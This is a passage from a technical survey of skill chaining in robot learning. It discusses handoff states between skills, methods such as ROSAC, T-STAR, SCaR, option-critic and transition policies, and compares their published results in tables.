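DiRL also has to restart the simulator from saved states, as does the method of Nouri and colleagues, and a physical robot can't do this. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest instead running the earlier policies from the beginning each time and trying again after a failure. The number of attempts depends on how reliable those policies are. If each skill in a ten-skill chain succeeds 81.4% of the time, as in the earlier invented example, the robot needs about six attempts at the chain for every training start of the tenth skill.

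### Training for any order

Reusable skills have to work in orders nobody has planned yet. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, use the example of a small racing car with one skill for each of five types of track segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. A track of 25 segments allows 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) sequences, too many to train on each one. They aim instead for the best possible performance on the worst sequence.

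They treat training as a game against an adversary. Whenever the car finishes a segment, the adversary looks at the car's state and picks the next segment. Let V(s, k) be the total reward that the car can expect if it starts skill k in state s and the adversary goes on picking the worst continuation. When a skill ends in state s, it receives credit for

min over k of V(s, k)

which is the value of the successor that would do worst from there. A car that reaches the end of a segment close to a wall and facing it has finished its own subtask, but the credit is low because the next turn will probably fail. The skill therefore learns to finish facing along the track. Its successors learn at the same time from the states in which it really ends.

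Because the adversary chooses after seeing the state, it can do at least as much harm as any sequence fixed in advance. The skills' score in the game is therefore a lower bound on their expected reward in the worst sequence. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best possible play. The proof doesn't cover their two practical algorithms, which use neural networks. ROSAC trains the skills together in long episodes. It needs no separate network for the adversary, because it usually picks whichever next skill has the lowest estimated value and otherwise picks one at random. AROSAC trains the skills in parallel from a shared pool of starting states. After each round it adds the newly reached end states to the pool, on the same principle as DAgger.

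In simulation, both algorithms outperformed four alternatives at driving up to 25 track segments and at steering a point-like robot through up to five rooms. ROSAC did better than AROSAC, though AROSAC can train skills in parallel. One alternative differs from AROSAC only in rewarding each skill solely for its own subtask. It trained successors from their predecessors' real end states, as in policy sequencing, but still couldn't complete long sequences. In the rooms, the robot sometimes went through the left half of an exit, and from there it had trouble reaching the right-hand exit of the next room. In these experiments, then, predecessors had to learn where to stop, even when their successors trained on handoff states.

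The method needs a reward for every subtask and a fixed set of skills that the user supplies at the start. Adding a skill later could change which end states are good, so the old skills might need more training. The adversary may matter less than crediting skills for good end states. In the rooms, a version that chose the next skill at random during exploration also learned good policies, although it needed more samples. With only three exits, random choices often produce the difficult orders. A household robot choosing at random among fifty skills would encounter any particular difficult order much less often.

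### How variation can build up along a chain

Widening the range of states from which a successor works has another drawback, which Lee and colleagues describe for furniture assembly. A skill that succeeds from more varied starting states may also end in more varied states. The next skill then has to cover this larger range, which makes its own end states more varied, so each skill in the chain has more to learn than the one before it.

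Part of the mechanism is that widening the second skill changes which runs reach the third. Before the change, runs that start with parts scattered about the table fail before the third skill begins. Afterwards, some of these runs reach the third skill, which then has to handle scattered parts too.

How serious this is depends on whether a skill reduces the variation it starts with. As an invented example, suppose the positions of objects vary by w centimetres when a skill starts and by aw + 1 centimetres when it ends, where the skill itself adds the extra 1 cm. The first skill starts with no variation. If a is 0.5, the variation never exceeds 2 cm, however long the chain. If a is 1, it reaches 10 cm after ten skills, and if a is 1.2, it reaches about 26 cm. Widening is harmless in the first case, but in the other two it keeps making the next skill's job harder.

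Both cases can occur in the same scene. A newly attached table leg sits in its socket no matter where the robot first picked it up, so a is close to 0 for that leg. The controllers of Burridge and colleagues, with their funnel-shaped domains, did the same for the whole state of the ball. But a loose part that the arm has pushed aside stays there, and another push may move it further, so a is at least 1 for that part. The cascade is therefore mainly a problem for objects that a skill disturbs but doesn't have to put anywhere in particular.

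Lee and colleagues looked for the effect in a chair assembly with four steps. They took 300 end states of the third skill at each of four points in training and plotted the objects' positions along the two directions in which they varied most. Under policy sequencing, the end states spread out as the skill learned to handle more starting states, and the final step failed, as the argument predicts. The plot illustrates the cascade but doesn't measure how fast it grows, because it covers one skill in one assembly and can hide variation in other directions.

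### Rewarding the predecessor for where it stops

Lee and colleagues propose a method called T-STAR, short for Terminal State Regularization, which keeps a skill's end states close to the states from which its successor has succeeded. They first train each skill separately, from starts in which the furniture parts vary by up to 2 cm and 3 degrees. The policy learns both from a task reward and from a reward for resembling demonstrations, with 200 demonstrations for each part. A second phase then trains all the skills together:

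1. Start skill i either from its usual scene or from a stored end state of skill i − 1.
2. If the run succeeds, add its first state to a record of good starting states for skill i, and its last state to a record of end states.
3. Train a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell the good starting states of skill i from the end states of skill i − 1.
4. Update the policy of skill i, giving it a bonus for successful endings that the next skill's discriminator scores highly.
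5. Repeat for every skill in turn.

The discriminator D_i for skill i minimises

E_good starts[(D_i(s) − 1)²] + E_predecessor's ends[D_i(s)²]

so it gives scores near 1 to states that are typical of successful starts and near 0 to states that are typical only of the predecessor's endings. The total reward for skill i is

λ₁ R_task + λ₂ R_imitation + λ₃ 1[s is a successful end state] D_{i+1}(s)

where the λs are weights. The factor 1[…] equals 1 if the skill has completed its subtask and 0 otherwise. A skill can't earn the bonus by undoing its own work, for example by closing the drawer that it was supposed to open.

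A short calculation makes clear what the discriminator learns. At a given state, the loss is smallest when D equals the density of good starts divided by the sum of the two densities. Suppose the successor starts only from the predecessor's end states, succeeds from state s with probability q(s), and succeeds with probability q̄ on average. The density of good starts at s is then q(s)/q̄ times the density of end states, and the best discriminator is

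D(s) = q(s) / (q(s) + q̄)

When q̄ is 0.8, a state scores 0 if the successor always fails from there, 0.38 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.56 if it always succeeds. In this ideal case the bonus ranks end states by the successor's chance of success, which is the signal the predecessor needs for training. In practice, T-STAR also uses starts from the usual scene and keeps records from before the policies changed. Its discriminator therefore partly measures how familiar a state is, and it may penalise an unusual end state from which the successor would have succeeded.

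Lee and colleagues tested T-STAR on a chair and a table, each with four parts to attach. Progress in the results table below is the average fraction of the four steps that a run completed.

| Method | Chair: progress | Chair: finished | Table: progress | Table: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for the whole job | 0.22 | – | 0.21 | – |
| Policy sequencing | 0.77 | 0% | 0.63 | 59% |
| T-STAR | 0.89 | 56% | 0.90 | 87% |

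Policy sequencing and T-STAR each used about 200 million simulator steps, half of them in the second phase, so T-STAR's advantage over policy sequencing doesn't come from more training. The single policy, which used the same task and imitation rewards and a similar total number of steps, typically attached only one part.

The chair result fits the cascade argument, since policy sequencing learned the first three steps and failed at the fourth. But the published figures, average progress of 0.77 and 0% of runs finished, are slightly inconsistent. A run that never finishes has progress of at most 0.75, so an average of 0.77 requires at least 8% of runs to have finished. The two figures may describe different sets of runs.

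A cascade explains the table result less well. If 59% of runs finished and average progress was 0.63, the failed runs completed only about a tenth of the job on average. Most of them can't have attached even one leg, and attaching the first leg involves no handoff. Policy sequencing's results on the table also varied widely between training runs. So some of T-STAR's gain there may come from more stable training of the first skill. This inference is tentative because it also assumes that both figures describe the same runs.

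The arm returned to its initial pose after attaching each part. Lee and colleagues say that T-STAR could in theory work without this step, but they did not test it. Their results therefore concern the arrangement of the furniture parts, not the pose of the arm. The arm's pose caused most of the loss in the LIBERO-Goal experiment. The policies also received the exact position of every part from the simulator, so they didn't have to recognise anything in an image.

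### Matching in both directions

*SCaR* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2024) builds on T-STAR with two changes. First, when training each skill on its own, it adjusts the weights of the task reward and the imitation reward, which T-STAR keeps fixed. It shifts weight towards the task reward when the robot is imitating the demonstrations badly and towards the imitation reward when it is imitating them well. Second, it uses a discriminator that works in both directions. The predecessor skill still earns a bonus for ending near the successor skill's good starting states, and the successor also earns one for starting states that resemble the predecessor's endings.

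It is less obvious why the second bonus should help, because a policy doesn't choose the state in which it starts. It could still affect behaviour by rewarding the robot for states near the handoff later in the run, or by changing which starting states count as good when the discriminators are next updated. In any case, both changes were associated with better results on six furniture assemblies and two sequences of kitchen tasks, all in simulation:

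| Method | Average progress, furniture | Average progress, kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sequencing | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| T-STAR | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| SCaR, matching in one direction only | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| SCaR, with fixed reward weights | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| SCaR | 0.94 | 0.78 |

(The averages for SCaR with fixed weights come from the results for the separate tasks, which don't match the published averages of 0.91 and 0.74.)

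These figures measure progress, not the proportion of finished jobs. On the chair, T-STAR's progress was 0.89, but its completion rate was only 56%. The comparison may also favour SCaR. On the chair and the table that Lee and colleagues used, the results for policy sequencing and T-STAR are identical to those from 2021, down to the spread between training runs, so Chen and colleagues probably reused them instead of running the methods again. Lee and colleagues trained each skill for at most 25 million steps before the second phase, while Chen and colleagues used 150 million when they tested single skills. If SCaR's chained skills had the same larger budget, some of its gain would come from extra training.

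The difference between the methods grew when Chen and colleagues applied an outside force to the robot's arm partway through two of the chair assemblies. T-STAR's progress fell by 30 points in both, and SCaR's by 11 in one and 15 in the other. SCaR also had a higher success rate than earlier chaining methods in a simple pick-and-place test on a real robot, a kind of result that most of this work lacks. Chen and colleagues leave real furniture assembly to future work.

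### Predecessors that have several successors

A predecessor trained to suit one successor may suit others less well. Suppose a skill can put down a box on the left, in the middle or on the right of a table, and that two other skills might come next, with these success rates:

| Where the box ends up | Successor B | Successor C |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 95% | 40% |
| Middle | 80% | 80% |
| Right | 40% | 95% |

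In a chain where B comes next, a method like T-STAR would teach the skill to put the box on the left. Someone who later reused the skill before C would get a success rate of 40%, even though the skill had become more reliable in the chain it was trained for. Worst-case training, as in ROSAC, would teach the skill to put the box in the middle. This protects both chains but lowers each one's success rate by 15 points compared with a specialised predecessor. If B follows in nine cases out of ten, putting the box on the left would give a higher average success rate, 89.5% against 80%. Designers can reduce this loss by restricting the adversary to realistic orders, which Jothimurugan and colleagues allow. A predecessor that received the identity of the next skill as an input could avoid the compromise, but it would have to be trained for each successor separately.

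Shaping the predecessor also can't change anything the task itself requires, such as the open drawer or the potato in the bowl, so the successor has to learn to work from the new state. With the can that was out of reach, the predecessor has to stop closer, because the successor can't learn to pick up something the gripper can't reach. Often both skills will need some training, and T-STAR, SCaR and ROSAC all adjust both.

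Training skills to fit each other sacrifices some of the modularity that made separate skills attractive. After joint training, a skill's success rate applies only to the chains it was trained in. Yang and colleagues object that repeated fine-tuning requires too much training when every transition brings a new kind of shift. Preparing each skill for every possible predecessor would still not cover all the shifts in longer chains, as the kettle and pan example showed.

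### More varied demonstrations

Instead of training cloned policies in the chain, one can collect demonstrations in many different scenes and hope that they cover the handoff states. Yang and colleagues tried this with the 44 LIBERO tasks they had used to measure the effect of scene changes. This time the program made every single change its rules allowed, which produced 1,727 altered scenes. They replayed the recorded movements of the original demonstrations in each scene and kept the successful replays, which raised the number of demonstrations from 2,000 to 57,000. The results below are for the altered scenes.

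| Method | Success, original data | Success, enlarged data |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, recurrent network | 25% | 31% |
| Cloning, convolutional network with transformer | 67% | 54% |
| Cloning, vision transformer | 74% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 54% | 54% |

Only the weakest policy improved, and two became worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the networks couldn't handle such varied images, and that the number of possible scenes grows too fast for any data set to cover. The second explanation fits long chains better than it fits this test, because each test scene contained a single change made by the same program, so most of them were probably in the training data already.

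The way they made the data suggests another explanation. If an open drawer blocks the original movement when it is replayed in a new scene, the replay fails and the program discards it. The enlarged data can therefore teach a policy to ignore harmless changes in the image, but it never includes a detour around an obstacle. If Yang and colleagues replayed every demonstration in every scene, at least a quarter of the replays failed, and those would include the cases in which the original movement no longer worked. The LIBERO-Goal resets indicated that blocked paths can cause much more of the loss than changed images. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding visual variety alone, but weaker evidence against adding demonstrations of how to act in the altered scene.

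Wagh and colleagues came closer to training on real handoff states. They fine-tuned the later skills in their BOSS-44 chains on 581 demonstrations that began from handoff states, mixed with the original demonstrations so that the skills would still work from their usual scenes. They describe the benefit of this step on its own as marginal. Using about ten times as many handoff demonstrations (6,073) did not increase the benefit.

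This result is narrow because the larger set came from the same source as the smaller one and so added few new kinds of states. Wagh and colleagues took the states from their recovery system, which first moves the scene partway back to normal, because they wanted the skills to tolerate an imperfect repair. In the unaided chain, the successor faces an unrepaired scene, and those states make up a different H.

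The positive and negative results also come from different kinds of learning. Policy sequencing, DiRL, ROSAC, T-STAR and SCaR all use reinforcement learning, so a policy that starts beside an open drawer can try several movements and learn from the reward which of them work. The simulated policies mostly received the positions of the robot and objects directly, except for the racing car, which steers by laser range readings. The policies of Yang and colleagues and of Wagh and colleagues learned from recorded actions and camera images, and a cloned policy can learn a detour only if the recordings contain one. Neither group tested new demonstrations in which a person starts from an unrepaired handoff state, steers the arm around the open drawer and pushes the plate to the stove.

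## Deciding when a skill should stop

Developers can also change a chain's handoff states by changing when the predecessor stops, without retraining any policy. In the room with the folding door, for example, letting the entry skill run for one more half-metre step would raise the charging skill's in-chain success rate from 0% to 100%. This fix requires knowing where the charging skill fails. Researchers have tried several ways for a robot to learn when to stop, which differ mainly in what the robot checks.

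### Three stopping rules on one trajectory

Most stopping rules are versions of one of these:

- The *completion rule* stops a skill when its postcondition becomes true.
- The *value rule* stops it when carrying on is worth less than switching to another skill, measured in expected future reward.
- The *readiness rule* stops it when the current state lies in the successor's initiation set.

The three can stop a skill at different moments in the same run. In this invented example, a robot drives towards a can that the next skill has to pick up. The driving skill's postcondition is that the can is visible, which is true from the first second. Each second of driving carries a penalty equal to ten percentage points of success. The last column gives the best result the robot can get by driving on, after subtracting the penalty for the extra time.

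| Time | Distance to can | Pick-up success from here | Value of driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.4 m | 0% | 45 |
| 2 s | 1.8 m | 0% | 55 |
| 3 s | 1.3 m | 10% | 65 |
| 4 s | 0.9 m | 70% | 75 |
| 5 s | 0.7 m | 85% | 82 |
| 6 s | 0.6 m | 92% | 84 |
| 7 s | 0.55 m | 94% | – |

The completion rule stops the robot after 1 second, when the pick-up skill can't succeed. The value rule stops it after 5 seconds, because 85 is the first figure in the third column to exceed the one beside it. The readiness rule with a threshold of 90% stops it after 6 seconds. Without a penalty for time, the value rule would stop it after 7 seconds, so the value rule can stop a skill earlier or later than the readiness rule. The value rule also compares alternatives instead of applying a fixed standard. So if the robot were heading for a spot where the pick-up skill never succeeds more than 20% of the time, the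 value rule would still hand over at some point, while the readiness rule would keep the robot driving until a time limit ended the skill.

When a job needs an intermediate result to last, the robot has to check both completion and readiness. In the kitchen example, the plate skill is ready while the drawer is still shut, so a rule that checked only readiness would stop the drawer skill before it had done anything.

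### Building skills backwards from the goal

The skill-chaining method of Konidaris and Barto can rely on readiness alone because the job has one final goal and the skills before the last exist only to lead towards it. The agent builds the chain in reverse:

1. It trains a skill that reaches the final goal and stops there.
2. It runs this skill from many states and trains a classifier on the successes and failures. The states that the classifier accepts form an estimated initiation set, Î₁.
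3. It trains a second skill, which earns a bonus for entering Î₁ and stops as soon as it does. In the notation for options, β₂(s) is 1 if s is in Î₁ and 0 otherwise.
4. It estimates the second skill's own initiation set, makes that the target of a third skill, and continues until the skills cover the job's starting state.

Konidaris and Barto tested the method on Pinball, a simulated game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles and into a hole. The state includes the ball's velocity, so a ball in the right place can still be outside the initiation set because it is moving too fast. To train the classifier, they counted every state on a run that reached its target within 250 steps as a success, and the first state of any other run as a failure. They also excluded states far from every known success, so that the classifier wouldn't generalise too widely. In averages over 100 runs,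 agents that used skill chaining were clearly ahead of agents without skills by the 50th episode. Agents given skills from earlier training did well from the start, so the skills seem to have caused the improvement.

Bagaria and Konidaris (2020) extended the method to neural networks and continuous actions in *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining*. Their agent first fits a classifier around the last few states of its early successful runs. It then runs the skill for a fixed number of episodes and refines the classifier, using runs that reached the target as positive examples and runs that timed out as negative ones. Then it freezes the classifier and starts training the next skill. In one test, the agent has to fetch a key and take it to a lock. The state records whether the agent has the key, so an initiation set can include a location when the agent is carrying the key and exclude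 it otherwise. In simulated control tasks, deep skill chaining did much better than an agent without skills.

This construction uses the estimated initiation set of each skill as the termination condition of the skill before it. If a skill reaches its target before its time limit, the next skill therefore starts in a state that its classifier accepts. Bagaria and Konidaris say that the agent solves the whole task as long as it executes each skill in the chain successfully. The classifier can still be wrong, however, and Konidaris and Barto say that their method gives no formal guarantees.

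### How errors in the initiation set spread

A classifier that wrongly rejects good states gives the preceding skill a smaller target, which may take longer to reach. Wrongly accepting bad states is worse because handoff states collect at the edge of the accepted region, where a classifier is usually least reliable. Training can add to the problem because the preceding skill gets a bonus for reaching any state the classifier accepts. If the easiest of these to reach are ones accepted by mistake, the skill will learn to go there. A classifier that is 99% accurate across all states could then be wrong at nearly every handoff.

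Errors can also spread back along the chain while the skills are still learning, as *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues, 2021) describes. A skill usually runs only from inside its estimated initiation set. A success there hardly moves the boundary, because the classifier already predicted it, but a failure pulls the boundary inwards, so the set tends to shrink. The preceding skill may then be stopping outside the set, so its target has to move. Its policy was trained for the old target and now fails more often, which shrinks its own initiation set and moves the target of the skill before it. Freezing each classifier, as deep skill chaining does, stops this process but can permanently leave the agent with a poor estimate of the initiation set.

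Bagaria and colleagues use two classifiers instead. An optimistic one determines where the agent may try the skill, so the agent can discover that the skill works in new places. A pessimistic one accepts only states from which success is very likely, and the predecessor aims for those. They also train each policy to reach any specified state within its target, so the policy can adjust when the target moves. By default, the agent aims for a state from which the successor has already succeeded. The agent also learns a model of how its actions change the state and uses it to choose actions. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, adding each of these changes in turn made the chain more reliable. Across their maze tasks, the full system needed at most a fifth as much experience as deep skill chaining.

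In their 2023 paper on initiation sets, Bagaria and colleagues address the classifier's training data by estimating the probability that the current policy succeeds from each state, q(s) in the earlier notation. They call this estimate an *initiation value function*. After each step, the estimate for the state the robot has just left moves towards the estimate for the state it has just reached, or towards 1 if the skill has succeeded. A classifier would label every state on a failed run as a failure, but the value function can still give that run's early states a high estimate if other runs passed through them and succeeded.

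The estimate can also correct old labels. If V(s) is the current estimate and Y is 1 for a recorded success and 0 for a failure, each record gets the weight

w(s) = Y V(s) + (1 − Y)(1 − V(s))

Once the policy succeeds from a state 90% of the time, a failure recorded there early in training counts for only 0.1, while a success counts for 0.9.

To stop the initiation set from shrinking, Bagaria and colleagues add a bonus to V(s) before comparing it with the threshold. The bonus is large where the agent has rarely tried the skill or where the estimate is changing quickly. An agent using this method solved a simulated maze that the comparison agents couldn't. For handoffs, though, the bonus should apply only during training. If the threshold is 0.9, a state with an estimate of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.35 counts as in the initiation set. A predecessor that stopped there would hand over a state from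 which the successor fails 40% of the time.

### Learning to stop from the reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) starts from the value rule. The agent learns the policies and termination functions of all its options together, using only the reward for the whole task. The designer supplies the number of options but no subgoals.

Let Q(s, ω) be the expected future reward if the agent carries on with option ω in state s, and let V(s) be the expected future reward if it chooses an option afresh. The difference, A(s, ω) = Q(s, ω) − V(s), is the advantage of carrying on. When the agent arrives in s, the option stops with probability β(s), so arriving there is worth

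(1 − β(s)) Q(s, ω) + β(s) V(s)

If Q is 0.6 and V is 0.7, raising β from 0.2 to 0.3 raises this value from 0.62 to 0.63. In general, a small increase in β changes the value by −A times the increase. Bacon and colleagues prove that the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the parameters ϑ of the termination functions is

− Σ μ(s, ω) × ∂β_ω(s)/∂ϑ × A(s, ω)

The sum runs over states and options, and μ gives more weight to pairs that occur often and early. Following the gradient makes an option more likely to stop where choosing again would be better, and less likely to stop where continuing is better. In a simulated building with four rooms, the options learned to stop most often near the doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways as useful.

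With more training, however, the options tend to shrink until each lasts only one step. If the agent always chooses the option with the highest value, V(s) is the largest of the Q values, so A can't be positive. The update therefore raises β wherever another option looks better and never lowers it. (An agent that sometimes chooses at random has a slightly lower V, which gives the best option a small positive advantage.) Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) add in *The Termination Critic* that noise in the value estimates can be enough to make another option look better. The reward doesn't favour long options either, because an agent that picks a good single action at every step can do as well as any agent with options. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) concludes that a termination function trained to maximise reward cannot help. If the agent uses the same value estimates to choose options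 and to decide when to stop them, the update approaches a rule that ends every option after one step.

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinkage by adding 0.01 to the advantage. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, interpret this kind of term as a penalty, η, for each switch. A + η then replaces A in the gradient, which favours stopping only where a fresh choice beats continuing by more than η. In their Atari games, the termination probability soon rose to 100% without the penalty. Adding it made the options in Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, last much longer and end mainly at intersections.

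Performance depends heavily on the size of the cost. In one version of the method, the score in the game Asterix rose from 1,950 without a cost to 5,400 at a cost of 0.02, then fell to 3,000 at 0.03. In Hero, the scores at the same three settings were 2,625, 20,100 and 13,490. A suitable cost also depends on how large the rewards are, so a value that works for one task may be wrong for another.

### Predictable end states and ready ones

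Harutyunyan and colleagues separate stopping from the reward altogether. The policy still learns from the reward, but the termination function learns to make the option's end state predictable. It minimises the entropy

− Σ P(x) log P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the option ends in state x, averaged over the states from which it starts. An option that always ends in the same state has an entropy of 0, while one that ends in four states equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. To lower the entropy, the algorithm learns a model of where the option is likely to end. It then raises the stopping probability in states where the option already tends to end and lowers it elsewhere. In tests, this concentrated the stopping points in a few states that the agent visited often.

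Predictable endings would make skills more like subgoal options, for which pair tests are enough. But if a skill doesn't affect an object, such as a kettle on the other side of the table, choosing when to stop the skill can't make that object's state predictable.

Low entropy also doesn't ensure that the next skill can start, because the entropy is equally low whichever single state the option ends in. A driving skill that always stopped exactly two metres from the can would get a perfect score, but the pick-up skill would fail every time. This objective therefore narrows the handoff distribution H without moving it towards the successor's initiation set.

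Option-critic's objective is more relevant to handoffs because V(s) includes the reward that later options will receive from s. If the pick-up skill fails from two metres away, V is low there, which favours continuing the driving option. This depends on accurate value estimates in the states where handoffs occur. Bacon and colleagues also assume that every option can start anywhere, which they call perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work. A penalty for switching reduces the number of handoffs but doesn't account for which states suit the successor, and it can delay a handoff past the best moment. Of the learned termination conditions described so far, only skill chaining's is based directly on whether the successor is likely to succeed.

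### Switching on a feasibility score

In *Sequential Dexterity*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) apply a readiness rule to a robot hand with 16 joints. In their main task, the robot searches a pile of 72 blocks for the right one, turns it to a useful angle, grasps it and inserts it into a structure. They point out that earlier chaining systems often switch skills after a fixed number of steps. With a hand this can fail, because the block may still be moving when the switch happens.

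Chen and colleagues first train the skills by policy sequencing, then train a network F for each skill after the first. F predicts the total reward the skill will earn if it takes over now. It receives the last ten observations because one alone may not show how fast the block is moving. Its predictions also serve as an extra reward for fine-tuning the preceding skill. The fine-tuning works backwards from the end of the chain, so the insertion skill's requirements can influence how the robot turns the block two skills earlier. T-STAR, by comparison, matches each skill only to its immediate successor.

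When the robot is working, the same networks decide when to switch. The feasibility score of skill i at time t is

c_i = F_i(last ten observations) / h_i

where h_i is a threshold based on the reward that the skill earns in successful runs. The robot goes through these steps:

1. It calculates the score of the last skill in the chain.
2. If the score is above 1, it runs that skill.
3. Otherwise, it checks the skill before that, and so on towards the start of the chain.
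4. If no score is above 1, it starts again with the first skill.

A predicted reward of 230 with a threshold of 200, for example, gives a score of 1.15, and the skill runs. Checking the skills from last to first lets the robot skip unneeded steps, such as turning a block that already lies at a good angle. It also lets the robot recover if it drops a block before inserting it, because the insertion score should fall and an earlier skill can take over.

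Chen and colleagues report that the feasibility function substantially increased the success rate. Policies trained only in simulation also worked on a real arm and hand, which is rare in research on handoffs. However, a score above 1 indicates a high predicted reward and doesn't give the probability that the skill will succeed. The networks also learn from the states in which earlier skills finished, but the robot uses them at other times too. For example, the insertion network has to score states in which the block is still in the pile, which are very different from its training data. If it mistakenly gave a high score, the robot would try to insert a block it wasn't holding.

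### Stopping vision-language-action skills

Rui and colleagues use a separate model to decide when a skill should stop because, they say, vision-language-action policies "lack a reliable stop signal". A cloned policy learns which movement comes next, but its training recordings don't mark when a skill is finished unless developers add a signal for it. In their household simulations, each skill therefore has a maximum number of steps: 800 for most skills, 1,200 for placing one object next to another, and 1,500 for opening a door. The separate model checks the camera images every 200 steps and stops the skill early only if it judges, with a confidence above 0.6, that the postcondition holds.

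The interval between checks affects the handoff state. Demonstrations of pressing a button last 291 steps on average. A policy that worked at the same pace would pass the check at step 400 at the earliest, so it would run for 109 steps, or about 3.6 seconds, past the point where its training examples usually end. Rui and colleagues plan to compare intervals of 50, 100 and 200 steps.

Two rounds of tests compared stopping conditions on the same ten jobs, with the same starting scenes and policies. In one round, the model judged a moving skill complete once the robot had reached the target's area. In the other, it applied a stricter condition that also required the target to be within arm's reach.

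| Result over ten jobs | Target area reached | Target within arm's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at moving to an object | 74 | 99 |
| Failures of readiness | 23 | 35 |
| Failures to find or identify the target | 31 | 37 |
| Failures of control, such as a missed grasp | 61 | 58 |
| All failed attempts | 115 | 130 |
| Jobs completed | 0 | 1 |

The stricter check exposed 12 more readiness failures and led to 25 more attempts at moving to an object. Some of the extra attempts are expected, because a stricter check rejects more endings and each rejection can lead to another attempt. Control failures hardly changed and remained the largest group. This suggests that stopping too far away did not cause most of the missed grasps, since moving closer should then have prevented many of them. The number of completed jobs rose from none to one, which was turning on a radio and worked only after the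 robot had moved again to get within reach. With one run per job, chance could explain that difference.

Rui and colleagues have also drafted a list of conditions for their proposed readiness test, which depends on the next skill. Before opening a door, the robot would have to see the handle or edge and be able to reach it. Before placing an object in a container, it would have to be holding the object, with the container in reach and its opening accessible. Writing one condition per skill is far less work than writing one per pair of skills. They haven't tested the list. None of its conditions explicitly requires a clear path for the arm, although the lack of one was the main problem with the open drawer.

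### States that the predecessor never visits

Even a perfect stopping rule can only choose among the states that the predecessor passes through. If a run visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the successor's chance of success after the handoff is at most

max q(s_t), taken over the times t at which the postcondition holds

This limit is 94% for the robot driving to the can. It is close to zero for the drawer and the plate, because the postcondition holds only once the drawer is open.

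Letting a skill run longer may bring the robot to better states for the handoff. But a cloned policy has usually seen no examples of what to do after its subtask is complete, so it may drift into unfamiliar states or undo its own work. Running longer also won't help if a driving skill always parks the robot on the wrong side of the table. The robot then needs movements that the driving skill doesn't make, which can come from retraining the skill or from a separate transition policy. A transition policy also has to learn when to switch to the successor.

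## Repairing the state between two skills

A robot can also leave both skills unchanged and take an extra step between them to change the state. The step may move only the robot, as re-homing does, or it may move objects too. It is in effect another skill in the chain, and it can also fail. Suppose the successor would succeed with probability q from the current state and q′ after a successful repair, the repair works with probability r, and a failed repair ruins the run. Repairing helps only if r × q′ is greater than q. With r = 0.9 and q′ = 0.8, repair raises the success rate to 72% for a handoff that would always fail, but lowers it to 72% for one that would have succeeded 80% of the time, so the robot has to know when to repair as well as how.

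### Transition policies

A *transition policy* is a learned policy that takes the robot from where one skill ended to a good starting state for the next. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2019) proposed the idea in *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies*, two years before T-STAR. They train one transition policy for each next skill, regardless of which skill came before it.

The obvious reward is 1 if the successor then succeeds and 0 otherwise, but an untrained policy earns it too rarely to learn much. The 2019 method therefore adds a *proximity predictor*, P, a network that estimates how close a state is to the successor's initiation set:

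1. The predecessor stops and the transition policy runs for at most 100 steps. It also learns when to stop.
2. The successor runs, unchanged, and either succeeds or fails.
3. If it succeeds, each state along the transition gets the target δᵏ, where k is the number of steps that remained before the successor could start and δ is a number below 1. If it fails, every state gets the target 0.
4. Training adjusts P to fit these targets.
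5. The transition policy earns the rise in predicted proximity at each step, P(s_{t+1}) − P(s_t), plus the value of P where it stops.

At first P is high for states that aren't in its training data, so the transition policy moves toward them. If the next skill fails from those states, they get a training target of 0 and P falls there. Further training therefore tends to correct mistaken estimates, which wouldn't happen with a classifier frozen early in training.

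One test was a simulated tennis serve in which an arm tosses a box and then hits it at a target. The serve succeeded 11% of the time without a transition policy and 92% of the time with one. A transition policy whose only reward was the successor skill's success did well early in training, but its performance then collapsed. Its transitions had grown longer and longer in response to failures, until it hardly ever earned a reward.

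Lee and colleagues assume that random exploration will sometimes find a successful transition. *LodeStar* criticises this assumption because a hand with many joints has far more ways to move, which makes a chance success less likely. Its system splits human demonstrations into skills and the free movements between them, then generates varied versions of those movements as training data.

### Imitating the successor

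Byun and Perrault (2021), in *Training Transition Policies via Distribution Matching for Complex Tasks*, train the transition policy to behave like the skill that follows it. The designer marks a stretch where the skills should change. For a two-legged robot that walks up to a hurdle and jumps it, this stretch runs from 4 metres to 3 metres before the hurdle. A discriminator learns to distinguish the transition policy's states and actions in the stretch from those of the jumping skill, and the transition policy is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the jumping skill's. The robot enters the stretch walking and should be moving as if about to jump by the end of it.

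Even among familiar states, the successor may fail more often from some than from others, so Byun and Perrault add a second network that chooses at every step whether to stay with the transition policy or switch to the successor. The network is rewarded if the successor then succeeds and penalized if it fails. This reward is as sparse as the one that caused trouble in 2019, but choosing between two options is much easier to learn than controlling every joint.

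Both papers used the same six simulated tasks. Each score is the average number of successes per run, with the maximum in brackets if the task has a clear one.

| Task | 2019: no transition policy | 2019: full method | 2021: no transition policy | 2021: without switching network | 2021: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up boxes (5) | 0.99 | 4.84 | 1.49 | 3.55 | 4.77 |
| Catch boxes (5) | 1.00 | 4.97 | 4.58 | 4.75 | 4.76 |
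| Serve (1) | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Walk back and forth | 1.02 | 3.33 | 1.26 | 3.11 | 3.97 |
| Jump hurdles (5) | 0.49 | 3.14 | 3.19 | 3.43 | 4.84 |
| Obstacle course (5) | 0.72 | 1.90 | 0.41 | 2.44 | 3.72 |

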